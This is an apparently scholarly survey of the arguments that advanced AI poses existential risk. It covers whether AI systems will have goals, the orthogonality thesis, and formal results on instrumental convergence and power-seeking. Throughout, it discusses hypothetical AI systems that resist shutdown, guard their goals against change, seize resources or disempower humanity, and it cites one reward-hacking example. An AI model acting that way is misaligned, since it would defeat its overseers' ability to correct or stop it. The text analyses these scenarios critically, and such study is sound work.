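Even a system with something like a goal may not have a goal of the relevant kind. A third participant suggests that Google Maps could count as having the goal of arranging the pixels on the user's screen to show the shortest route. That goal concerns almost nothing else in the world, so on this description the program has almost no breadth, like the charity's program when it only answered questions.

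Bostrom also suggests that giving a superintelligence "an explicitly agent-like structure" can make it more predictable and transparent. If a system is going to pursue goals anyway, engineers are better off knowing where to look for them. But this is a poor reason to build an agent if engineers can reliably build a tool, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely a tool is to become an agent by accident. Bostrom gives a reason to think that it might, which supports part of the agency premise by showing that accidental agency is possible, but he leaves open how likely it is.

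### Agency as a premise of its own

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked that many people assume a superintelligent system has a utility function, and that he did not know their reasons. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) treats agency as a claim that needs reasons. It divides the case for risk into four premises: people will build AIs more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will gain control as a result. The second premise covers possession and action, as well as much of breadth, since it specifies large-scale goals.

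Ngo distinguishes the objective for which engineers design a system from the goals that the system itself has. He does not think that expected utility theory captures the second idea, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. He proposes six abilities instead:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
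- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: effects that are large or far in the future can change its choice.
- Coherence: the system as a whole works towards the plan it has chosen.
- Flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

A system can have each ability to a greater or lesser degree, and Ngo counts it as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of them. He argues that a system will develop this combination only if training selects for it, however intelligent it is. In a discussion of the report, he describes an AI that is rewarded for solving maths problems and never has a chance to acquire resources during training. It might learn the goal of solving the problems by any available means, or of solving them only by thinking. Both goals would earn the same reward, but only the first would give the AI a reason to seize computers.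 In Ngo's account, breadth therefore depends on training as well as on the options a system has later.

Carlsmith, who wrote his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out a longer argument. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he assesses each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems.
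2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
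6. This will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith originally put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He estimated the probability of the first premise alone at about 65%.

A system has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The definition therefore requires both having objectives and acting on them. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to choose moves, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan does not qualify unless it chooses what to write in order to promote some objective of its own. A system that can only answer questions may qualify if it chooses its answers in this way.

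Strategic awareness covers part of breadth. A system has it when its models are good enough to predict, for instance, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo plans but lacks this awareness, because it models only the board. The definition of an APS system leaves out the rest of breadth. Carlsmith says explicitly that such a system need not have long-term objectives, ongoing plans or any particular opportunities to act, so it might have an objective that it will achieve within a minute. His argument therefore relies on the later premises, about what deployed systems will do, to establish that systems will have enough time and options for power to be worth seeking.

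Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect APS systems, and relies most on the first, which is that they would be useful. Many things people want done, such as running a company or a series of experiments, seem to require choosing actions for their likely results. The second reason is that training a planner may be the cheapest way to automate a task, even one that doesn't require planning. He compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable, so carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wants a table that burns. The third reason is that planning may arise as a byproduct when engineers train a system intensively on something else, such as predicting text.

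Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to need agentic planning, at least at the level systems had reached when he wrote. He thinks people have a poor record when they argue that AI will need some ability for a task because humans use that ability. He would find it substantially reassuring if systems without planning and strategic awareness could do the same work.

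Planning may also come from several programs working together. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's work. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combination aims at higher earnings even if no single program does, so someone who checked each program separately for goals could miss this one.

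Carlsmith defines APS systems, then states instrumental convergence only for those that plan in pursuit of problematic objectives. He expects such systems to seek power by default, and calls this an empirical claim that could have exceptions. One exception would be a system that runs an electrical grid and plans to send all the electricity to one of two towns, but never considers a plan that involves gaining power over people.

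He then admits that he has tried to build into his definitions the assumption that such a system will seek power when power would serve its objectives and it is able to recognise this. He says that the prediction may not hold on weaker definitions, and that one could use a weaker concept at one point in the argument and a stronger one at another. Part of the conclusion therefore still comes from a definition. A stricter definition of "agentic planner" makes it safer to predict that agentic planners will seek power, but harder to show that people will build any. MuZero is an agentic planner in the weaker sense, so its existence is not much evidence that companies will build systems that notice every useful form of power and plan accordingly.

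### How far the premise has moved from definition to argument

Between 2008 and 2021, the agency premise went from being part of a definition to being argued for. Anyone who accepts Omohundro's use of the term "artificial intelligence" has accepted that AI systems have goals, but a reader can accept all of Carlsmith's definitions and still think that people will have little reason to build APS systems.

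But the change was uneven. Omohundro argued for the premise in 2008, though his argument started from systems with preferences. Bostrom dropped Omohundro's definition in 2012 but did not replace it with an argument until 2014. Some later work went back to assuming goals, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* did in 2018 when it restated the orthogonality thesis. Some years after Carlsmith, Bales and colleagues still wrote that the assumption "may deserve further scrutiny". Others have continued to argue for the premise, including Katja Grace in her outline of the case for risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think training for capability produces goal pursuit.

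The kind of argument also affects what people could do about the risk. Shah pointed out that if mathematics required every superintelligent system to pursue goals, the only way to make one safe would be to give it good goals. If such systems will pursue goals because people choose to design them that way, people could try to build something else that does the same work. Carlsmith's argument from usefulness leaves that choice open, though people who decline to build planners would give up some usefulness. His argument from byproducts is more worrying in this respect, because engineers could decide against building a system with goals and get one anyway.

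## Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Even if advanced AI systems do have goals and act on them, the case for risk may fail for another reason. Müller and Cannon argue that it relies on one kind of intelligence to make a machine dangerous and on another to let the machine have any goal. They reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of human control.
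2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. Häggström traces it back at least to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would far surpass people. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis.

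Müller and Cannon think that the argument's two premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, are both true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The singularity claim concerns general intelligence of the human kind, but more of it. Bostrom describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal without questioning the goal. If they are right, the argument makes the same mistake as concluding that Tom may sell beer because anyone with a licence may sell beer and Tom has a driving licence.

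Someone could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for a part of general intelligence. That wouldn't show that it holds for the whole, just as the fact that a person's muscles can be used for any plan doesn't show that the person would carry out any plan.

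### One notion for both premises

The argument would be valid if both premises used the same notion of intelligence, so Müller and Cannon look for one that makes both true. If both premises are about general intelligence, a machine that outthinks people in virtually everything should be able to reflect on its goals and change them, as people sometimes do. A woman whose parents raised her to count grains of sand, for example, could come to think it a waste of her life and stop. The machine might still be unable to reflect on its goals, or never bother to, or reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. But Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments for this, because people do sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

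Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, yet it threatens nobody. It works within a frame, which is Müller and Cannon's term for the range of things a system treats as relevant to its problem. AlphaGo's frame is the board. Omohundro's imagined chess machine is dangerous because it considers things other than chess moves, such as how to get more computing power. People step outside the frame too, as when an adult lets a small child win because the point is for both to enjoy the game.

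Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem hardly changes during the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. She decides which objectives matter now, and she may withdraw from one battle to win the war. A machine would need something like her intelligence to escape human control. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reconsider its situation so widely would not also reconsider its goals.

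Müller and Cannon's main example is an imagined, vastly improved AlphaGo. On the usual account, this program could think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. It apparently could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find the line between these two groups of thoughts arbitrary.

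The line has a principle behind it, though. The thoughts on the first side all concern what would make winning more likely, so a program whose goal is to win has a reason to pursue them wherever they lead. It has no such reason to consider the value of promises, unless breaking them would make it lose games. Similarly, the general gives up a battle because that helps to win the war, so she widens her frame without reconsidering her final goal. To do what Müller and Cannon's argument requires, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning, and a general can be brilliant without asking that.

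### Two attempted repairs

Müller and Cannon consider whether an extra assumption, such as relativism about goals, could rescue the argument. If no goal is really better than any other, reflection can't reveal a better one, and the orthogonality thesis could hold even for general intelligence. They object that people who warn of existential risk could then only mean that extinction is bad in their own ethics, and could not even discuss whether their ethics is better than one that welcomes extinction. They also say that nobody making the case for risk has openly adopted and defended this assumption.

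They exaggerate the drawbacks. Häggström is highly sceptical about objective moral truths, but he says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. People who want to keep living also don't need a theory of ethics to agree that a machine about to kill them is dangerous.

The other candidate is moral insight without moral motivation. Philosophers call a human version of this weakness of will, in which someone sees that she ought to help and does nothing. A machine might likewise see that its goal is wrong and pursue it anyway. Müller and Cannon object that this assumption would itself need considerable support, and that anyone who adopts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. The second objection is odd, because a machine that knows its goal is wrong and keeps it is the sort of machine the thesis allows. Dung interprets the thesis this way, writing that a superintelligence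 might be better than anyone at answering the question of what it ought to do and still not care.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He first considers how a superintelligence might fail to improve its goals. He rules out an inability to reflect on them, since a superintelligence can by definition do whatever people can. He also rules out its adopting a new goal and failing to act on it, because he takes a system's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a more intelligent machine would do it even more, but he thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design.

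His main argument is about revising goals. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is deliberating, its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, so it compares how many would result from keeping its goal and from switching. In most situations, keeping the goal leads to more. This is the reasoning behind goal-content integrity, one of the five means on Bostrom's list.

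Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its goal in its source code. The captor orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* contains other cases of this kind. Häggström counts even the maximiser's change of goal as instrumental reasoning, since it makes the change for the sake of paperclips. He can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

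He answers the Go example by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A superintelligent Go program can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking one, because people can, but it may not conclude that keeping it is better. Greater intelligence makes a thinker less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Likewise, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" and the number of wins is the same either way, an intelligent program will see that keeping the promise is not better.

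Müller and Cannon probably wouldn't accept that meaning of "better", and Häggström anticipates this objection. We could define the moral words independently of the program's goal, for example in terms of more pleasure and less suffering in the world. The program might then believe that killing everyone would make the world worse in this sense, and still kill them because it cares only about Go. This version of the reply is stronger because the program can have every true belief that Müller and Cannon could want it to have.

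The reply would fail if any sufficiently intelligent agent would inevitably discover objective moral truths and act on them, an objection that Dung draws from Häggström's earlier work. Häggström calls this possibility the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but cannot rule it out. His answer to Lindenfors was that a machine which switched to a worthier goal would never have been a paperclip maximiser. He admits that the Tall Order exposes some circularity in this answer, because the answer assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

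Even the Tall Order might not keep people safe. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only objective good. In that case, a superintelligence that acted on this truth would have strong reasons to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not advocate it.

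Stuart Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there are also possibilities between the two extremes. A machine's goal might change as the machine reflects, until it settles. It could settle on almost any goal under the orthogonality thesis and on only one under the Tall Order, but there might instead be a few dozen possible final goals. Engineers would then have less freedom to choose the final goal, and they would need to give the machine a starting goal that leads to one that is good for people.

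Häggström concludes that the argument for risk survives, because a risk is a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, and nobody should be certain that the Tall Order is true. He recognises that this is a very low bar. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, but he bases that estimate on reasons he gives in a book, not on his answer to Müller and Cannon.

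### Whether considering a goal leads to changing it

Müller and Cannon rely on the inference that a system able to consider a goal is likely to revise it. Dung rejects this inference. He accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal, but argues that it might have no motive to change it, since changing it would usually be a loss as judged by its present goal. Similarly, many parents can follow a philosopher's argument that their own children matter no more than anyone else's, but few love their children less afterwards.

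But people do sometimes seem to change their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations. The first is that people's final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise, and that any goal they do revise is only a means. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. It also makes the claim hard to test. If the woman who counted sand gives it up, we can always say that she only did it to please her parents. The second explanation is that intelligence and final goals may be independent in AI systems but not in people, because a reward that engineers choose may determine a system's goals. This is more promising, but it makes the answer depend on how engineers train a system.

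Even if reflection did change a machine's goals, it might not make them kinder. Two patriots from rival countries could each reflect for years and remain patriots, because neither finds a reason to prefer the other's country. An intelligent person can also use her ability to defend what she already wanted. Müller and Cannon could reply that the results of reflection are not random, and that most people who thought hard about counting sand would judge it the same way. But much of this agreement may come from people's similar bodies, needs and upbringings, which a machine might lack.

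Häggström's argument has a weakness too. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. A critic of the paper gives an example in an online discussion. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. There seems to be no day on which she neglects a goal she has. The critic thinks she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and pressing the button was a necessary means.

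Another participant in the discussion gives two formulas that help to locate the disagreement. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, let V_0 be the agent's present way of assigning value to states, and let V_t be the way it will assign value at time t. The agent could choose its actions to maximise either of these expected totals:

E[Σ V_0(s_t)] or E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

An agent that maximises how well the whole future meets its present goal has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that maximises how well each moment meets the goal it has at that moment has no such reason, and might prefer to give itself a goal that is very easy to achieve. Häggström's paperclip maximiser judges the future by its present goal, so his argument works for that machine. But intelligence alone does not determine which of the two an agent maximises.

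This doesn't help Müller and Cannon much. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* claims only that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational, and one of its authors accepts in the discussion that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons. Being free to drop its goal also doesn't give an agent a reason to adopt a better one.

The charge that the argument is invalid therefore seems too strong. The first premise requires a machine that could escape human control, and Dung thinks it plausible that a machine could do this if it surpassed humans in some strategically important domains. Such a machine would have to understand people well, perhaps including how they reflect on ethics. But it could understand their ethics without acting on it, as an anthropologist can understand a taboo without following it. In a passage quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*, Bostrom similarly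 allows that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might have "impeccable instrumental rationality" without fully understanding them.

If so, both premises can use one notion of intelligence: skill at finding means within a very wide frame. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that AIXI, the theoretical design for maximising reward across a great range of environments, has no way to revise its reward function. No computer could run AIXI, so it is weak evidence about real machines, but it shows that wide competence need not include reflection on goals. Machines that people actually build might still tend to reflect on their goals and improve them, and the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to think otherwise.

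### How this differs from the missing premise

Müller and Cannon disagree with Häggström about what a machine would do with its goal, but both sides grant that it has one. The agency premise is about whether the machine has a goal at all, and whether it acts on that goal with enough time and enough options. The two questions are independent. A Go program might want to win, rob banks to do so and never question the point of winning. It would satisfy the agency premise, and Müller and Cannon would be wrong about it. Another program might discuss which goals are worth having as well as any philosopher, whenever anybody asks, but have no goal of its own to revise.

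Häggström's argument from goal integrity also assumes that the machine already has a goal, because a machine without one has nothing to protect. He remarks in passing that whether people have final goals is debatable. If they do not, people are generally intelligent without them, and someone needs to explain why a superintelligent machine would have them.

Both problems arise in Müller and Cannon's discussion of moral insight without motivation. A paperclip maximiser lacks only *moral* motivation, since it is strongly motivated to make paperclips. But Müller and Cannon add that an AI system "may lack motivation altogether". They ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be an existential risk, but answer neither question.

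The first of these questions is whether the agency premise could be false of a superintelligence, since a superintelligence with no motivation at all would have no final goals. The charity's planning program, when it only answered questions, is a reason to think so, at least if such a program could become capable enough. Dung mentions a stronger claim by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues that systems trained purely by supervised learning, which means learning from examples with correct answers, cannot in principle have goals.

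Instrumental convergence would not apply to a system without final goals, but people could still use it to do terrible things. A government might ask it how to disable a rival country's power stations and then follow its plan. Müller and Cannon warn in their conclusion that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

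## From what would serve a goal to what a system will do

An advanced AI system that has a final goal will not necessarily do everything that would serve it. Yet Bostrom states in his instrumental convergence thesis that certain means would be widely useful, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Several philosophers reject this inference from what would be useful to how agents will behave.

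### Being useful and being pursued

Thorstad uses "Goal Realization" for the claim that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He uses "Goal Pursuit" for the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He finds that later writers often state only Goal Realization and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

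His counterexample is money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he might well fail.

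Bostrom acknowledges such cases in a note listing reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology. It might have no use for the technology, find that it takes too many resources, or have a final value that requires it to abstain. An agent that abstains because of such a value is in the same position as Thorstad outside the bank. So by Bostrom's own account, usefulness is one consideration among several, and "implying" is too strong.

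Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources and technology would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us. He answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is true of downsides such as breaking a law, which matter only to an agent that minds breaking it. But the chance of failure also depends on ability, and a more capable agent will fail less often at most things, whatever it wants. The reply therefore somewhat weakens the billionaire example, where the obstacles are effort and a low chance of success, but not the bank example, where the obstacle is something else the agent values.

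Even Goal Pursuit is not enough to predict a catastrophe. Most people seek some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue such goals so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The case for risk depends on this claim, which is much stronger than the other two.

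An AI might lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank. Engineers sometimes reward the wrong thing, as when an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but points out that they vary in severity. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also have a goal nobody intended. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that this outweighed everything. As evidence that advanced systems need not have goals this badly wrong, he describes asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral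 reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can know what people would object to without caring about it.

Thorstad objects that a system could leave a useful means alone because it values something else more. This objection would stand even if the whole agency premise were true. A system could also leave a useful means alone because no goal guides what it does, but Thorstad sets aside this more basic doubt about whether AI systems are well modelled as having and optimising goals.

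### Two goals out of three

Some defenders of instrumental convergence try to avoid assuming anything about a particular agent's values by counting the possible goals that would favour an action.

An agent can let its operators switch it off, which leads to outcome 1, or it can stay on and then choose between outcomes 2 and 3. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat the values it gives to the three outcomes as independent draws from one continuous distribution, like three random numbers between 0 and 1. The six rankings are then equally likely. Outcome 1 comes first in two of them and outcome 2 or 3 in the other four, so staying on is best with probability two-thirds.

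In this example, staying on serves more goals than being switched off because it leads to a choice between two outcomes, while being switched off leads to only one. The agent doesn't have to fear being switched off for this to hold. If staying on led to a choice among n outcomes, it would be the better option for n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 99% for n = 99.

However, this is a share of goals, and it predicts behaviour only for a system that picks the best option according to such a goal. A lamp on a timer, for example, could go off at ten, burn until morning, or burn until the bulb fails. Two-thirds of the possible rankings favour staying on after ten, but the lamp goes off at ten anyway because no ranking affects what it does. Similarly, if a system picked the best option according to its goal half the time and otherwise let its operators switch it off, it would stay on in one case out of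 three.

The example also leaves out costs, which matter in Gallow's and Thorstad's cases. Suppose the three values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and resisting the operators costs the agent an amount c on the same scale. The share of goals for which staying on is still best is

2/3 − c + c³/3

With c = 0.2, staying on is better for about 47% of goals, so being switched off is now better for most of them. Whatever its goal, the agent has more outcomes to choose from if it stays on, but whether that outweighs the penalty c depends on how much better the extra outcomes are.

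The assumption about random draws matters just as much. Suppose training tends to make agents content to be switched off, so that the value of outcome 1 is evenly distributed between 0 and 2 while the others still lie between 0 and 1. Half the time, outcome 1 is worth more than 1 and is therefore best. In the other half, it is still best a third of the time. Being switched off is then best in two cases out of three, which reverses the original result.

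### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind in 2021, and Thorstad examines it as a leading formal argument for convergence. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and gives less weight to later rewards. In one of their environments, the agent can enter a left room, a right room, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Both rooms allow further moves, and the right room allows slightly more.

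One option is larger than another if, after some relabelling of states, it opens up a copy of every future that the other does, plus others. The theorem is that, if the agent cannot reach either set of states any other way, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of rewards among the states favour the larger option as favour the smaller one. In this sense, "most" rewards favour the right-hand room over the left-hand one, and either room over shutdown.

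The three-outcome example works the same way. The rewards 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways, and four of these give the 5 to outcome 2 or 3. Any three different numbers give the same result, so this version of the count does not require independent draws.

The theorem compares actions by whether they belong to an optimal policy, a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. It therefore applies to systems that have something to maximise and succeed in maximising it. This means it assumes the possession and action parts of the agency premise and cannot be evidence for either. It also assumes some breadth, since the environment offers further choices. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but only when the agent following the policy values distant rewards almost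 as much as immediate ones.

An earlier model has the same limit. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions and considers an agent that has no preferences about one of them, such as the region where people live. If the agent could build solar panels there that produced at least as much energy as it took to build them, doing so would never leave it worse off, and any extra energy might be useful elsewhere. Such an agent would need a positive reason to leave people alone. The model is a good answer to anyone who expects an indifferent machine to ignore us, but it applies only to the kind of machine the paper defines, one that "simply takes the best possible strategy".

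### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad does not dispute the theorem's proof, but he objects to what people infer from it. One of his objections is that a tendency to avoid shutdown does not show that a machine would try to disempower humanity. The tendency is relevant if someone says that we could simply switch off a machine that was trying to do so. In the model, having power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could want power in this sense to save the whales. Thorstad is right about this, but resistance to shutdown would itself be a problem for operators whose main safeguard is the off switch.

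He also doubts that the problem would be hard to fix. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep in various ways, that the agent can never leave. If the off state in the three-outcome example became ten dream states, there would be twelve outcomes. With the value of each drawn independently, the best outcome would be in Dreamland ten times out of twelve, so most goals would favour going there.

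A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then the danger has an easy remedy. The defender could instead reply that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second reply. But if it is right, the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to how attractive the option is, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number. Goals are plausibly usually about the outside world, where differences between states matter more than differences between sheep, but this is an assumption about the content of an AI's goals, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

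Thorstad's deepest objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards, because the agent acts on the values it has. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have had those values. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

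The objection shows that we need to know how training produces values before we can judge how likely an AI is to prefer staying on, and the model of Turner and colleagues does not represent training. The objection does not show that AI systems will have good values. Thorstad had parents and a moral education, and he assumes that a superintelligence would have at least a fair capacity to learn morality, which others may doubt.

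### What random desires favour

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and calculates what she would be likely to do. In a single choice between two options, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, however different the options are. If she could either gather resources or dance, for example, she would be no more likely to prefer gathering resources.

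Biases appear when Sia has more options or can make further choices later. Gallow finds that she would tend to make choices that leave her more choices afterwards. In one of his examples, she is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With three prizes, the logic is the same as in the three-outcome example. Taking the first prize rules out the other two, so she takes it only if she prefers it to both.

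But a bias towards further choices is not a bias towards survival, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with one chance in six of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose the game has at most nine rounds and she commits to a complete plan at the start. She can plan to pull the trigger anywhere from zero to nine times, so she has ten plans, and nine of them begin with pulling it. If her desires made her equally likely to adopt each of the ten, she would probably start by risking her life. Similarly, killing all humans might remove a threat to Sia's future choices, but it might also leave her with fewer choices to make, because other people's actions often force decisions on us.

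With random desires, she would also favour options that leave less to chance. An option with one certain outcome will sometimes be the best available and sometimes the worst, while an option that might lead to any of twenty outcomes is seldom either, because its value is an average over them. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Improving one's own mind may leave more to chance, because it is hard to know what one will decide afterwards.

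All of these biases may be small. Gallow notes that a person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is not likely to pick either. He concludes that the biases he finds give, at best, weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Even to reach this conclusion, he assumes that Sia has desires and always acts on them perfectly.

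### When power predicts behaviour

Gallow also warns that the convergence claim can become true by definition. If "power" means an ability to achieve one's ends that has no drawbacks, then power is useful, but so are birthday candles that have no drawbacks. Tarsney, who partly defends the claim that agents will seek power, responds to this worry by defining power without mentioning the agent's own ends. On his definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

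Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first allows everything the second does and something more. If the first position extends the agent's reach in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept some small risk or sacrifice to get there. This makes the result more than a matter of definition. The result also roughly covers survival, because an agent that stays alive can usually still do nothing, with much the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, but has other options as well.

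Real choices are rarely so clear, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking by power will work uses a choice that can be illustrated with a hiring committee. Three people have applied for a job. A committee member can veto one of them, and the chair will then toss a coin to choose between the other two. Or the member can back one applicant, who will then have a 60% chance of getting the job while the others have 20% each.

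Which option gives her more power depends on what she wants. If she would be happy with anyone except Smith, she should use the veto, which guarantees a good result, while backing someone acceptable gives her only an 80% chance. If she would be happy only with Jones, she should back Jones, which gives her a 60% chance, compared with 50% if she uses the veto. In cases like this, we cannot use the fact that power is useful for most goals to predict which option a committee member is more likely to choose. We would need to know something about what committee members tend to want.

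The prediction is better when agents could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. The difference between vetoing and backing no longer matters to someone who can appoint whomever she likes. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility and have a good chance of getting it, unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for that much control, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

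Tarsney's definition of power also leaves open whether one agent's gain is another's loss. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one agent's gain in power probably does come at least partly at the others' expense, but Tarsney leaves the details to future work. Until someone works them out, his results support something like Goal Pursuit for some agents in some situations, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

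The agents in these proofs all pursue goals. Tarsney stipulates that they maximise expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical of the coherence arguments meant to justify it. He also gives zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally, because such a system "has, in effect, no final goals". That is sensible in a study of agents, but it means the results cannot show how many AI systems will be agents. He adds that he has not argued that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

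### Whether an agent will keep its goal

Gallow largely agrees with Bostrom about one item on his list, the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. Suppose Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, cares only about which one she gets, and can first change her desires so that she will choose *a*. If she already prefers *a*, the change makes no difference to her. If she prefers *b*, the change would make her choose the option she now likes less. So she sometimes has a reason to keep her desires and never has a reason to change them. Gallow finds that this bias toward keeping her desires remains when she may also care about the change itself, and he expects it in many other decisions, though not all.

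In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They can still accept Gallow's result about Sia, an agent who compares whole futures by the desires she has now, as long as they deny that every instrumentally rational agent must compare futures that way.

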